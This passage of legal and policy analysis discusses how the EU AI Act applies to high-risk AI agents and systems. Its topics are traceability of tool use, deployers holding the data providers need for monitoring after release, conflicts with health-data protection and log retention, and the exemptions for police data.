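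*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. This does not mean that all high-risk agents are illegal. A provider that logs every tool call and limits the agent to approved tools can at least trace what the agent did. The paper recommends starting with a full list of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects.

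Such a list gives an assessor something definite to check. If the recruitment agent starts using a tool that is not on it, the provider knows that the original assessment did not cover that tool. But an agent can also combine approved tools in a new way, for example by searching the web for applicants' social media profiles and using them in its ranking. The agent then judges people on different information, even though its tools are the same. The provider would have to decide whether that is a substantial modification, and as of early 2026 the AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents.

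### Who holds the data

Providers must analyse how their systems perform after release, but the data they need is usually held by deployers. A sepsis model's provider needs to know which patients developed sepsis, and that information is in the hospital's records. Article 72 of the AI Act refers to data that "may be provided by deployers". Article 26 requires deployers to inform providers "where relevant", but it does not require them to hand over patient records. A provider would be wise to secure access to the data in the sales contract.

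Data protection law limits what the contract can allow. Health data have special protection in the EU, which the AI Act leaves in place. If a hospital uses Article 4a to process data on patients' ethnicity for a bias check, it may not pass the data on to the provider. The hospital may find that the model misses sepsis more often in patients from a minority, but the provider can't examine the individual records to find out why.

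How long logs are kept causes a similar conflict. Six months may be enough for sepsis alerts, but if a loan defaults after three years, a bank that had already deleted its logs could not match the outcome to the prediction. The Act requires logs to be kept for a period that suits the system's purpose, so a bank may need to keep them for longer, while data protection law requires it to delete personal data it no longer needs.

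Part of the solution is for hospitals to analyse their own data and share only the results, as each health system did in the 2026 comparison of the Epic models. A provider could send hospitals a program that calculates sensitivity, false alarms and differences between groups, and then collect the totals. Hospitals would need staff to run the program, and totals for very small groups could still identify individuals.

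Monitoring after release is weakest for systems used by the police. Articles 26 and 72 both exclude the sensitive operational data of law enforcement authorities from their monitoring requirements, so a provider of facial recognition software may never learn how often its system misidentified people.
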